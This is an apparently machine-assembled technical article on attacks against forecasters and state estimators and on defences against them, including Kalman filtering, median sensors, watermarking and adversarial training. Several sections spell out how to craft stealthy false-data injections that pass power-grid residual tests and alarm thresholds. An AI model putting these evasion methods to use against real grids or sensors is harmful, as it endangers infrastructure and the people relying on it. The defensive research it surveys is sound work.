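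*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that attacks on a car's path have limited practical use, and studies an observation attack instead. The adversary deceives the victim's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, so that the victim misjudges the state of a nearby object. This gives the prediction model false information without tampering with the model itself.

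Falsifying a single point in the scene was enough to cause serious prediction errors. In tests on a public driving dataset, the attack led to collisions in up to 63 percent of cases, and to other dangerous reactions. It uses physical objects to deceive the lidar, but like the cart of phones, it is an observation attack because it changes real traffic only through the victim's reaction.

A false prediction of a vehicle's path can be dangerous even if it is brief. New sensor data arrive many times a second and may soon correct it, but a car at 72 kilometres per hour travels 20 metres in one second. A false hurricane forecast would have to persist through several updates before a city acted on it.

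The table below compares the attacks, but its numbers are not directly comparable because the studies used different measures and gave their adversaries different powers. Some figures are averages and others are worst cases. The table has no row for a state attack on a weather forecaster because none of these studies tested one.

| Attack and study | Reach | Cost | Persistence | Effect on accuracy |
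|---|---|---|---|---|
| False weather data, Imgrund and colleagues | Starting states for the whole globe | Noise up by about 0.08% or less for a false extreme | One forecast tested; real use would need repeated changes | Average change of 24.6 °C at the 0.25% limit |
| False temperatures, the 2019 companion study | Temperature inputs only | Changes of up to 1 or 5 °F | Test lasted 300 hours | Errors over 1,200 megawatts at the worst hours |
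| Hijacked appliances, the 2021 load-altering study | Internet-connected appliances | One device for every 2 kilowatts | Not measured | No forecaster tested |
| Misleading path, Cao and colleagues | One real car | The path must be drivable | Not measured | Prediction error up by more than 50% |
| Deceived lidar, the 2024 lidar study | What the victim's sensor detects | A single point in the scene | Not measured | Collisions in up to 63% of cases |

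## Telling a false reading from a real change

When a reading surprises a forecaster, either the process has changed or the reading is wrong. The forecaster should adjust the forecast to a real change and ignore a false reading. Statisticians faced this problem with ordinary data errors long before anyone studied attacks on forecasters. Fox's 1972 study of outliers in time series appears to have been the first, according to *Detection of Outliers in Time Series* (Watson, Tight and colleagues, 1991), a review of ways to repair faulty traffic counts.

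Fox distinguished additive outliers (isolated bad readings) from innovation outliers (disturbances to the process). A traffic counter that jams for a day produces an additive outlier. A snowfall that keeps cars off the road for several days is closer to an innovation outlier. In the river example, one false reading is an additive outlier and one push is an innovation outlier, whether or not anyone intended them.

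### What the next reading adds

Suppose again that a factory warms the river by 10 degrees before Monday's reading, or that somebody adds 10 degrees to Monday's figure in the file. Monday's innovation rises by 10 either way, so Monday's data can't separate the two. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, found the same problem with the last reading of any series. The estimated size of an outlier there is the same for all four types they consider, so it is "impossible to empirically distinguish" the type.

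The innovations differ from Tuesday on. The table shows what each event adds to the readings and to the innovations of the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.5.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings after a push of 10 | +10 | +8 | +6.4 | +5.12 |
| Innovations after a push of 10 | +10 | +4 | +1.6 | +0.64 |
| Readings with one false reading of 10 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
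| Innovations with one false reading of 10 | +10 | −4 | −1.6 | −0.64 |

From Tuesday on, these innovations equal the changes in forecast error worked out earlier.

Fox's model had no instrument noise, which makes the patterns simpler. If a forecaster correctly gives its readings full weight, the push would produce a single innovation of 10, and the false reading would produce innovations of 10 and −8. In the river example, the push leaves a tail of positive innovations because the filter at first treats half of it as thermometer error.

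Natural innovations have a typical size of 1.4, which can hide these patterns. Suppose the forecaster knows that something added 10 degrees on Monday, considers both causes equally likely, and judges by the sign of Tuesday's innovation. It will be wrong about 0.2 percent of the time, or 29 percent if the event added only 2 degrees. Using every later reading as well would only lower the 29 percent to about 27, because the difference between the two patterns shrinks by 60 percent each day.

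Waiting a day can't improve Tuesday's forecast, because the forecaster has to issue it before Tuesday's reading arrives, but it can improve Wednesday's forecast a lot. If the forecaster correctly concludes that Monday's reading was false, it can recompute its estimate without it. If it correctly concludes that the river really warmed, it can discard its prediction for Monday and restart from Monday's reading. In both cases the expected squared error of Wednesday's forecast is about 1.04, compared with 3.56 for the ordinary filter and 1 without an attack.

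### False readings that follow the river's own course

An adversary who can edit several days' readings can make a false change look like a real one. Adding 10 degrees to Monday's reading, 8 to Tuesday's, 6.4 to Wednesday's and 5.12 to Thursday's produces exactly the readings that would have followed a real push of 10 degrees on Monday. The innovations and forecasts are therefore the same as well, even though the river hasn't changed.

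The forecaster that waits for Tuesday's reading does worse here than the ordinary filter. Because the innovation is positive, it treats the warming as real and restarts from Monday's false reading. Its forecast for Wednesday is then 6.4 degrees too high, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary filter.

A state attacker can also make a real change look like a false reading. If the factory warms the river by 10 degrees for Monday and cools it by 8 for Tuesday, the record shows one odd reading and then a return to normal. The forecaster will probably blame the thermometer, although it was right.

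The forecaster cannot distinguish the real event from the imitation by analyzing these readings, because the readings are the same in both cases. It needs information from outside the record, such as readings from a second thermometer or knowledge of what the factory was doing. It can still tell that something unusual happened, because a push of 10 degrees is about twelve times the size of a typical natural one.

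### Power meters that agree with one another

The same problem arises with many instruments at a single moment. Grid operators estimate the state of a power grid from more meters than there are unknown quantities, and use the surplus to catch bad readings. In the linear version of the method, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where x is the state, e is the meters' errors and the matrix H gives the reading each meter should show. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and looks at the residuals, z − Hx̂, which are the parts of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. An alarm goes off if the residuals are too large overall.

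Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an adversary who knows H can get past this test. Suppose two power lines supply a town, with a meter on each line and a third meter for the total, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The lines really carry 30 and 20 megawatts. The meters are typically off by 1 megawatt, but the example leaves these errors out.

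| Readings (line 1, line 2, total) | Estimated flows | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 50 (true) | 30, 20 | 0 |
| 36, 20, 50 | 34, 18 | 12 |
| 36, 20, 56 | 36, 20 | 0 |

With one surplus meter and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm threshold for the sum of squares is 3.84. Falsifying only the first meter sets off the alarm, but if the attacker also falsifies the total by the same amount, the three readings are consistent again and the operator accepts the full error of 6 megawatts.

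In general, the adversary adds Hc to the readings, where c is the chosen error in the state. The best estimate moves by exactly c, so the residuals, (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), still equal z − Hx̂. In the example, c is (6, 0) and Hc is (6, 0, 6). The false river readings have the same form, where c is 10 and H is the column 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, which turns Monday's temperature into four days of readings.

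With m meters and n unknowns, an adversary who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out some undetected attack. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a grid with 1,122 meters and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In most cases, falsifying 10 meters was enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

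They also say the attack is difficult because the adversary has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which power companies guard closely, and because many of the meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd even if no alarm goes off.

Liu and colleagues used a linear approximation of a grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extended the result to the full nonlinear equations for alternating current. The sets of readings that obey these equations form a curved surface. A residual test measures how far the readings are from that surface, so it can't detect false readings that lie on it.

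Xiao and Weng also found that an adversary doesn't need the grid's exact configuration. They built the general form of the power equations into a neural network, trained it on 1,440 past sets of readings, and used it to shift readings along the surface. On simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, the false readings passed the standard test at least as often as genuine readings would at the chosen false-alarm rate. They passed a learned detector even more often.

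Their theorem assumes that the network reproduces every normal reading exactly, including its noise. A trained network won't do this, so the simulations are better evidence. The attack changes readings throughout the grid, so it needs access to many more meters than the ten in the earlier simulation. Neither detector compared readings from one moment to the next, which might have revealed the attack because the shift started suddenly.

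### Conditions for an undetectable attack

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied monitors that also follow the readings over time. Their model includes both state attacks and attacks on the readings, by an adversary who knows everything about the system. Without noise, an attack is undetectable if and only if the system could have produced the same readings from some other starting state without any attack.

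Detecting an attack is easier than identifying which parts of the system the adversary has corrupted. A monitor can't identify an attack if a different attack on as many parts or fewer would have produced the same readings.

Suppose a river has a perfect thermometer and no natural pushes, and an attacker makes its readings too high by 10 degrees, then 8, then 6.4 and so on. If the false readings start with the first one, the forecaster can't detect them, because the river could have started 10 degrees warmer. If they start later, the forecaster can tell from the jump that something has happened, but not whether the readings are false or a real push warmed the river by 10 degrees. With a single thermometer, no sequence of false readings can be distinguished from a real change, because some sequence of pushes would have produced the same readings.

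For linear systems in general, Pasqualetti and colleagues reduce the question to a pair of equations. In daily steps they are

Ax + Bg = sx

Cx + Dg = 0

Here x is the nonzero gap between the true state and the state the readings suggest. A and C are the matrices for the process and the instruments, as before. The attack is g, and B and D mark the parts of the process and the instruments that the adversary controls. Under the first equation, the gap grows or shrinks by a factor s each day in a way the process allows. Under the second, the false readings hide the gap completely. An undetectable attack exists whenever the two equations have a solution. For the river, s = 0.8 solves them without any push if the adversary falsifies every thermometer in the water.

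A monitor that compares only readings taken at the same moment, as the power-grid test does, can't detect any state attack, because the instruments are measuring a real change and their readings still agree with one another. A monitor that follows readings over time can detect some state attacks. It also makes false readings harder to hide, since an adversary must imitate the process at every step to avoid detection.

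A monitor can also send a test signal into the system. The river's operator might release warm water at a secret time and check that the thermometer readings rise. This would expose an adversary who replays last month's readings, but not one who adds false degrees to the true readings, because those readings would still rise with the warm water. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that such signals give no extra protection against the worst-case attack in a linear system.

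Noise gives an adversary more freedom. Every attack that is undetectable without noise is still undetectable with it, and small falsifications that resemble ordinary noise can also escape detection.

### Filters that resist one type of surprise

A forecaster that can't identify the cause of a surprising reading still has to decide how much to change its estimate. If the reading is 10 degrees above the estimate and the forecaster thinks the change is real with probability p, raising the estimate by 10p degrees minimises the expected squared error.

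With even odds, this means raising the estimate by 5 degrees, as the river's Kalman filter already does. This is also the safest response to an adversary who knows the forecaster's rule and can choose either attack. The two possible errors always add up to 8 degrees, so any other response would make one of them larger than 4.

Ruckdeschel and colleagues describe one filter for bad readings and another for real changes. Each filter suits a forecaster who is sure which to expect. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell the two apart immediately after a suspicious reading, and they leave the case where both can occur to other work.

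The filters were compared in 10,000 simulated runs of two processes, with bad readings or jumps in the state at about a tenth of the time steps. Each did best on the outliers it was designed for. The filter for real changes handled bad readings even worse than the ordinary Kalman filter did, and the filter for bad readings could not follow the jumps at all.

On clean data both performed almost as well as the Kalman filter, so the protection adds little error. In the river example, capping each correction at 2 degrees would increase the estimate's mean squared error by less than 0.1 percent in a single step, because genuine corrections that large are rare. The cap adds substantial error only when the river's temperature really jumps.

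Ruckdeschel and colleagues also tested smoothers, which use later readings to revise past estimates. Smoothing improved the estimates on clean data and on data with isolated bad readings. After real jumps, however, the smoother designed for jumps did worse than the corresponding filter, and the researchers left the reason for further study. Whether it helps to wait for later readings therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

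### Alarms and false alarms

Most monitoring systems sound an alarm when the innovation, or some other measure of surprise, passes a threshold. They don't try to identify the cause. A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms, so operators usually choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match.

This limits the adversary but still allows a stealthy attack, one that doesn't raise the alarm rate. If each false river reading exceeds what the forecaster expects by just under the threshold, as in an earlier example, the forecast ends up too high by twice the threshold, apart from noise. The table gives the results for one reading a day.

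| False alarms | Threshold | Largest lasting error without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 18 a year | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 a year | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 a year | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 in ten years | 5.1 | 10.3 |

In the first row, the operator accepts 180 times as many false alarms as in the last, but the possible error is still about half as large. A better approach is to add a second alarm based on many days together, because the adversary's innovations always have the same sign and add up, while genuine ones cancel out over time.

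An alarm on the 30-day average innovation, set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, would have a threshold of about 0.66 and would reduce the largest lasting error from 7.3 degrees to 1.3. An adversary who needs only one bad forecast could still concentrate the attack in a few days. If the innovations of the previous weeks happened to cancel out, this could push the forecast about 5 degrees too high without setting off either alarm.

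Anand and Pappas measured how much damage an attack can do while staying below the alarm threshold. They tested a neural forecaster that predicts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead, which they had already trained on attacked data to make it more resistant. Their attack changes the inputs step by step and stops before it would set off the alarm.

The attack raised the average error from 46 to 108 kilowatts when the alarm was based on the size of the prediction error and set to give two or three false alarms a year. It raised the error to 225 kilowatts when the alarm was based on a neural network that learns what normal inputs look like and was set to give four or five false alarms a month. The averages come from 50 forecasts spread over a year.

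The first alarm did better against a stealthy adversary, who can make any change that the alarm doesn't catch. It kept the total error to less than half of what it was with the second alarm, with far fewer false alarms. Anand and Pappas make the same point about stealthy adversaries elsewhere in their paper, but they consider the second alarm better because the attack caused less error per unit of change to the inputs.

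### Offsets that fade from view

As shown earlier, a constant false offset becomes less visible as the filter absorbs it. An offset of 3 degrees in the river readings raises the first innovation by 3, but later ones settle at only 1 degree above normal. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measure how visible such an attack is at any moment. For a single instrument, their measure is

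(shift in the innovation)² / (2 × variance of the innovation)

For the river, this is 2.25 on the first day and 0.25 on later days. An innovation typically multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.5 on the first day but by only 1.3 on a later day.

Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman filter is the best detector at the moment an attack begins, whichever instruments the adversary has falsified, because no filter has had time to adjust to the offset and the Kalman filter has the least noise in its innovations. Other gains can do better later. If the river's gain is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the later innovations stay 1.67 degrees above normal, and each one typically multiplies the odds by 1.9.

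The lower gain makes the forecasts less accurate, but the operator can use one filter for forecasting and a second, slower one for the alarm. The slower filter will also react to a real warm spell that keeps the river 3 degrees warmer, so the operator still has to find out whether the readings are false or the river has warmed.

Several papers from 2025 try to limit the damage from attacks that go undetected. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) assumes that every detector misses some stealthy attacks, so it designs the detector to minimise the harm those attacks can do, as well as to catch as many attacks as possible.

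This works only if the harm has a limit, so *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) analyzes only systems where the error a stealthy attack can cause is limited.

*Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) derives the conditions under which an attack on a network of sensors that exchange data can cause unlimited error in a sensor's estimate. Suppose a sensor can measure everything about the process except one combination of quantities. A strictly stealthy attack can cause unlimited error in that sensor's estimate only if the process never mixes the hidden combination with the quantities the sensor measures. If the process does mix them, errors in the hidden part eventually affect the readings, so the adversary can cause only a limited error without being noticed.

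## Redundant sensors and protected data sources

An alarm reacts only after false readings have arrived. A forecaster can also use enough separate instruments that a few false readings do little harm, or make the readings harder to falsify.

### Three thermometers in the river

Suppose the river is 2.3 degrees above average and has three thermometers, each with a typical error of 1 degree. The forecaster uses the median (middle) reading.

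| | Readings | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.9, 2.4, 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 degrees added to the third reading | 1.9, 2.4, 13.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 degrees added to the second reading | 1.9, 12.4, 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| River 10 degrees warmer | 11.9, 12.4, 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

One false reading can change the median only because the thermometers are noisy, as in the third row, and the median always stays between the two genuine readings. An adversary who controls one of these thermometers can raise the median by only about 0.56 degrees on average, however much they falsify the reading. The median is slightly noisier than the average on ordinary days, with a variance of 0.45 for three readings compared with 0.33.

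A real change moves all three thermometers, so the median follows it. The extra thermometers help a factory that wants a high forecast. Because the median is more reliable than a single reading, the Kalman filter's best gain rises from 0.5 to 0.66. A push of 10 degrees then raises the next forecast by 5.3 degrees instead of 4. The forecast error falls from 4 degrees to 2.7, but the factory may not care about accuracy.

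### The number of false sensors a forecaster can tolerate

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when a forecaster can recover the exact state of a process even though an adversary controls q of its sensors. The forecaster knows how the process evolves but not which sensors are false, and there is no noise. The false readings can have any size and follow any pattern. Recovery is possible if and only if, after the removal of any 2q sensors, true readings from the rest over time would still be enough to determine the state.

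The factor of two arises because the adversary can create a tie. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. If the first state is the true one, the adversary can falsify half of those sensors to match the second. The forecaster then has two explanations, each requiring q false sensors, and no way to choose between them. In the simplest case, two thermometers show 2 and 12, and either could be the false one. With three thermometers, any one still gives the temperature after the other two are removed, so the forecaster can tolerate one false thermometer.

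Counting instruments isn't enough when they measure different things. In the earlier example of a town with two power lines, the meters for line 1, line 2 and the total showed 36, 20 and 50 megawatts when line 1 carried 30. The mismatch set off the alarm, but a false reading from any one of the three meters could explain it.

| False meter | Flow on line 1 | Flow on line 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
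| Line 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Line 2 | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Total | 36 | 20 | 56 |

A second meter on the total would rule out the last row but not the other two. If the operator instead adds a second meter to each line, the readings become 36 and 30 for line 1, 20 and 20 for line 2, and 50 for the total. The only explanation with a single false meter is then the correct one, that the meter reading 36 is false.

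Readings from different days can make up for missing instruments. If water takes a day to flow from an upstream stretch to a downstream one, a downstream thermometer eventually responds to the temperature of both, but an upstream thermometer never responds to the downstream temperature.

No arrangement can tolerate false readings from half of the sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate any smaller number, in the sense that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would. Real systems are often exceptions because many of their coefficients are exactly zero. For example, the meter on line 1 doesn't respond to line 2. Five meters could in principle tolerate two false ones, but the town's arrangement tolerates only one at any single moment.

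The forecaster also has to find the right explanation for the readings. The most reliable method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would account for them, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added sensor and passes a million with 20 sensors. A faster method chooses the state with the smallest total disagreement with all the sensors. For thermometers measuring the same temperature, this is the median reading. The faster method can fail where the exhaustive search succeeds, because a few very sensitive sensors can outweigh the rest.

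### Detecting a false reading without finding its source

A forecaster needs fewer sensors to detect that some readings are false than to recover the true state despite them. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), detecting up to k false sensors requires that the state can still be determined after any k sensors are removed, while recovering the state requires that it can still be determined after any 2k are removed. The table applies both conditions to perfect thermometers in the same water.

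| Thermometers | False ones the forecaster can always detect | False ones it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If two of three thermometers agree on a false reading, their disagreement with the accurate one will set off an alarm, but the median will also be false.

An operator may encrypt its readings so that even the computer processing them can't see them, but then that computer can't easily check whether they agree. The 2025 paper modifies the encryption so that one number, the mismatch between the readings and the expected values, can be read without the secret key.

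In Paris, no other station showed the suspicious jump in temperature, so a contract that used the median of three stations would have been almost unaffected. Polymarket's contracts now use a different airport but still depend on a single station.

### Sensors that fail together

The number q counts sensors, but an adversary may be able to control several by breaking into one place. Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on the link between a sensor and its receiver as an attack on the sensor. If all three river thermometers send their readings through the same box, someone who controls the box controls all three readings. A flaw in one manufacturer's software or a heater placed beside three thermometers on the same post could have the same effect.

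In May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations in France stopped receiving weather information at once. franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026) traced this to a commercial dispute between the manufacturer, La Crosse Technology, and eMessage, the company that broadcast the signal. The outage was not an attack, but all the stations depended on one source for that information, so a false signal could have reached all of them too.

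Spreading the instruments out makes them harder to attack together but less useful as checks on one another. Two thermometers in the same pool should nearly agree, but two weather stations on opposite sides of a city can differ by several degrees even when both are accurate, so a falsification smaller than that will pass unnoticed.

In *Sparsity in control problems*, Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) survey secure estimation and point out that each new sensor adds an unknown as well as a reading, because that reading may also be false. More sensors help only if the forecaster can assume that the adversary controls few of them. The usual justification for this assumption is that the sensors are far apart and the adversary's resources are limited, but this justification is weaker when the sensors share a network or supplier.

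### Estimating the falsification as well as the state

The survey describes the theory as well established for forecasters that can collect several rounds of readings before making an estimate. Methods that update with every new reading are less developed, and much of the recent work on them assumes that each false offset stays constant.

A constant offset is easier to separate from real warmth because real warmth fades. Suppose a river keeps 80% of its warmth from one day to the next, nobody pushes it, and a noiseless thermometer shows 12.0 on Monday and 11.6 on Tuesday. If x is Monday's real warmth and o is the offset, then x + o = 12.0 and 0.8x + o = 11.6, so x is 2 and o is 10. If the river kept all its warmth, the two equations would be identical and the forecaster couldn't solve them. Ballotta and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that the same problem arises in any linear system with a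 part that neither grows nor fades, and they note that some models of power networks have such a part. The forecaster must then rely again on most of the sensors not having been tampered with.

The new methods estimate the state and each sensor's offset together. After every reading, they adjust these estimates to fit the data, then move each estimated offset a fixed distance towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero. This favours explanations in which only a few sensors give false readings. The survey lists noise, nonlinear processes and offsets that change over time as open problems. A real weather or electricity forecaster would face all three.

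### Checking one reading

A forecaster that can't add sensors may still be able to verify some of its inputs. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, ask which ones to verify. The forecaster moves first and publishes its model and its choice of defence. The adversary studies them, sees the true readings, and falsifies whatever the defence still allows. The forecaster then makes its forecast from the false readings. Its loss is the square of the shift that the attack causes in the forecast. The forecaster never learns this loss because it never sees the true readings.

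The forecaster knows the limits on the adversary's changes but not the adversary's target, costs or measure of success, so it prepares for the worst case. Alfeld and colleagues prove that this is the same as facing an adversary who wants the largest possible shift in the forecast. No adversary with a particular target can cause a larger shift, and one whose target happens to be the most distant reachable forecast will cause that shift.

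For a linear forecaster, the shift an attack causes in the forecasts doesn't depend on the true readings, so the forecaster can choose its defence before they arrive. In the paper's example, the forecaster predicts Friday's share price as 1.5 times Thursday's price minus Wednesday's, and predicts Saturday's in the same way from Thursday's price and Friday's forecast. An extra unit on Wednesday lowers the two forecasts by 1 and 1.5, a loss of 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. An extra unit on Thursday raises them by 1.5 and 1.25, a loss of 1.5² + 1.25² ≈ 3.81.

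If the adversary's squared changes can total at most 1, the worst attack on both days causes a loss of 6.92. Verifying Wednesday reduces this loss to 3.81 and verifying Thursday reduces it to 3.25, so the forecaster should verify Thursday. For longer series, a standard matrix calculation (the singular value decomposition) finds the worst attack under each possible defence.

Alfeld and colleagues then fitted order-5 models to about a month of daily prices from each of ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas and the Russian ruble, and forecast seven days ahead. Verifying the price on the single best day reduced the worst-case loss by 78 percent for the ruble and by more than 97 percent for silver, with the other markets in between. Because the loss grows with the square of the forecast shift, the largest shift fell by about 53 to 83 percent.

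In all ten markets, the best day to verify was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight. This isn't a general rule, because in 10,000 random stable models, verifying the most recent day was best in only 49 percent and verifying the day with the largest weight was best in 55 percent. Neither was best in 24 percent.

The large reductions are probably partly due to the choice of data, because market prices tend to stay near their latest value and a model fitted to them puts most of its weight on that value. The tests also assume that verification always works. Even when it does, it will confirm the higher figure if a trader has really moved Thursday's price.

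### Signed readings

A sensor can protect each reading by signing it. It uses a secret key to compute a short code from the reading. Anyone who changes the reading on its way to the forecaster can't produce a matching code without the key. The signed message also needs a time or a serial number, because otherwise an adversary could resend last month's readings with their valid codes.

A signature proves which device sent a number and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the number is true. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues point out in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that someone can get around this protection by heating a temperature sensor, which will then sign the wrong temperature. The covered rain gauges in Colorado could likewise have signed their low readings. Signatures wouldn't necessarily have stopped the false edit to the map of Ukraine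 either, because a person with permission to edit a map may also have permission to sign it.

Sensors therefore also need physical protection, such as fences, cameras and seals that show whether someone has opened a case. This is practical for a few official stations but much less so for the hundreds of thousands of personal weather stations that also supply data.

### Watermarks in the process

An operator who controls part of the process can use the kind of secret test signal described earlier. Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) designed such signals in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. The operator adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to the normal control signal. On the river, the operator might toss a coin each night to decide whether to warm or cool the water by half a degree.

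The operator then calculates the trace that these changes should leave and compares it with the readings. Genuine readings tend to be higher when the trace is higher, but replayed or invented readings are unrelated to it, so their correlation with the trace averages zero over many days. The trace usually still appears in readings from a faulty instrument, which helps the operator distinguish faults from attacks.

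The watermark makes the process less steady, and strengthening it to expose replays more reliably disturbs the process more. The nightly half-degree changes would raise the variance of the river's temperature from 1.89 to 2.58. The operator knows about the changes and can allow for them, but to every other forecaster they are extra noise. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that made control 30 percent worse by the usual quadratic measure.

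Such signals don't expose an adversary who adds a false offset to the true readings, because the altered readings still carry the signal's trace. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli (2017), in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*, suggest encrypting the readings as well. An adversary who can't read them can't add an offset and has to replace them, which removes the trace and exposes the attack. But a heater beside the thermometer raises the reading before it is encrypted and leaves the trace intact, so neither protection works against it.

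The paper on active detection proposes another way to detect adversaries who know the system well. On the river, the operator could run some of the water through a side tank, vary the tank's cooling at random, and measure its temperature too. An adversary who warms the river and subtracts the added warmth from the main thermometer's readings would also have to correct the tank's readings, without knowing how fast the tank was cooling. In the water-tank simulation, a similar arrangement easily revealed an attack that would otherwise have gone undetected.

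All these tests require someone to act on the process. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), for example, the devices that control a plant detect the false sensors and can switch off automatic control. A weather forecaster can't secretly warm the atmosphere, and an analyst who forecasts a company's profits can't secretly place orders with it and still be forecasting its ordinary business. To use these tests, a forecaster that only watches the process would need an operator to share the secret signal.

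### Responses to state attacks

Better sensors can help with a state attack if they measure the push. If a meter on the factory's outflow shows that the factory added 10 degrees, the forecaster can include them in its prediction and avoid the extra error. But the factory still gets its higher forecast, and it now has a reason to falsify the meter. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2020 result for an adversary who controls some sensors and some of the devices that act on the process. The forecaster can still recover the state, but the sensors must meet a stricter condition than they would if the adversary could only falsify readings.

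Otherwise, the defender has to make pushes less profitable. Suppose the factory earns a fixed amount for each degree it adds to the forecast, and the cost of a push grows with the square of its size. Doubling the cost halves both the size of the most profitable push and the factory's profit. Halving the payment also halves the push but cuts the profit to a quarter. Limiting how much anyone can win from a forecast may therefore deter more attacks than raising the cost of attacks by the same factor, especially if the adversary must first buy equipment.

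Averaging a price over time can make it more expensive to manipulate. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports that Polymarket is changing its contracts on seven cryptocurrencies to settle on the average price over a period, which makes a brief jump less valuable to a manipulator. If the period were an hour, pushing the price up for one minute would have a sixtieth of its former effect. This works only if the price falls back afterwards. If it stays up, one early purchase raises the rest of the average too.

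Sensors can't detect a push that comes after the forecast, so the forecaster's users have to leave room for error instead. A grid operator with 500 megawatts in reserve can supply the 250,000 air conditioners from the earlier example even though its forecast missed them, but it pays for that reserve every day. A self-driving car can keep enough distance to brake whether or not the driver ahead changes lanes. This protects it from a misleading manoeuvre but makes it slower in ordinary traffic.

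## Training and screening forecasters against false inputs

A forecaster that can't verify its readings may have to use false ones. Its developers can train it to react less to small changes in its inputs, which limits how far an adversary can shift the forecast. Its operators can also screen each set of readings and reject or repair any that look false.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own forecaster and retrain it on the results. The usual procedure is:

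1. Train the forecaster on genuine readings.
2. Take a batch of past readings and compute the falsification that would harm the current forecaster most, within some limit.
3. Retrain the forecaster on the falsified readings, keeping the true later values as targets.
4. Go back to step 2, because the most harmful falsification changes when the forecaster does.

The river shows what this does to a model. Suppose the thermometer is perfect and the forecast is b times the latest reading. Ordinary training gives b = 0.8. In adversarial training, the false change to each reading can be up to ε degrees, always in the direction that makes the error bigger. An error of r degrees grows to |r| + bε, so training minimises the average of

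(|r| + bε)²

A smaller b reduces the adversary's part of this error. The best value of b is 0.59 if ε is 0.5 degrees, and 0.30 if ε is 1 degree. But the forecaster's error variance on genuine readings then rises from 0.68 to 0.76 in the first case and to 1.15 in the second.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a neural network that predicts ten related series together. The adversary could falsify the histories of some series, but not the history of the one whose forecast it was trying to distort. A second model learned to produce such attacks while the forecaster learned to resist them.

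Adversarial training helped more on road traffic data than on electricity data. On the traffic data, the strongest fixed attack doubled the ordinary forecaster's loss from 0.23 to 0.46 but raised the adversarially trained forecaster's loss only from 0.18 to 0.20. On the electricity data, the trained forecaster's loss rose from 0.22 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary forecaster. Against a randomised attack on about three of the electricity series, the trained forecaster had a higher loss than the ordinary one (0.81 compared with 0.72).

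### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing can protect a forecaster without retraining it. The operator adds random noise to the readings, makes a forecast, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and averages the forecasts:

g(x) = average of f(x + e)

Here f is the original forecaster and e is noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose a network predicts 0 when a reading is below 5, and 10 when it is above 5. Falsifying a reading of 4.9 as 5.1 moves the forecast by 10. With σ = 1, the smoothed forecasts for those readings are 4.6 and 5.4, so the same falsification moves the forecast by only 0.8.

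Smoothing has no effect on a linear forecaster, because the noise it adds averages out. The river forecast from a reading of 3.0 is 2.4 with or without smoothing. Smoothing helps only where a network's forecast changes abruptly between similar inputs.

It also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, proved a limit on how far a falsification can move the predicted distribution of a single series. Their limit holds for very small falsifications. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to several series and to falsifications of any size. They proved that an attack can change any predicted cumulative probability by at most

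√d × (size of the falsification) / σ

where d is the number of series and the size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With ten series and σ = 1, this limit reaches 1 when the size is only 0.32. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so for larger attacks the guarantee is true but useless.

Both guarantees cover the forecast shift, not the forecast error, so a forecaster that always predicted the same number would satisfy them perfectly. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) also centres its guarantee on the model's own prediction, so the operator can compute the guarantee when making the forecast.

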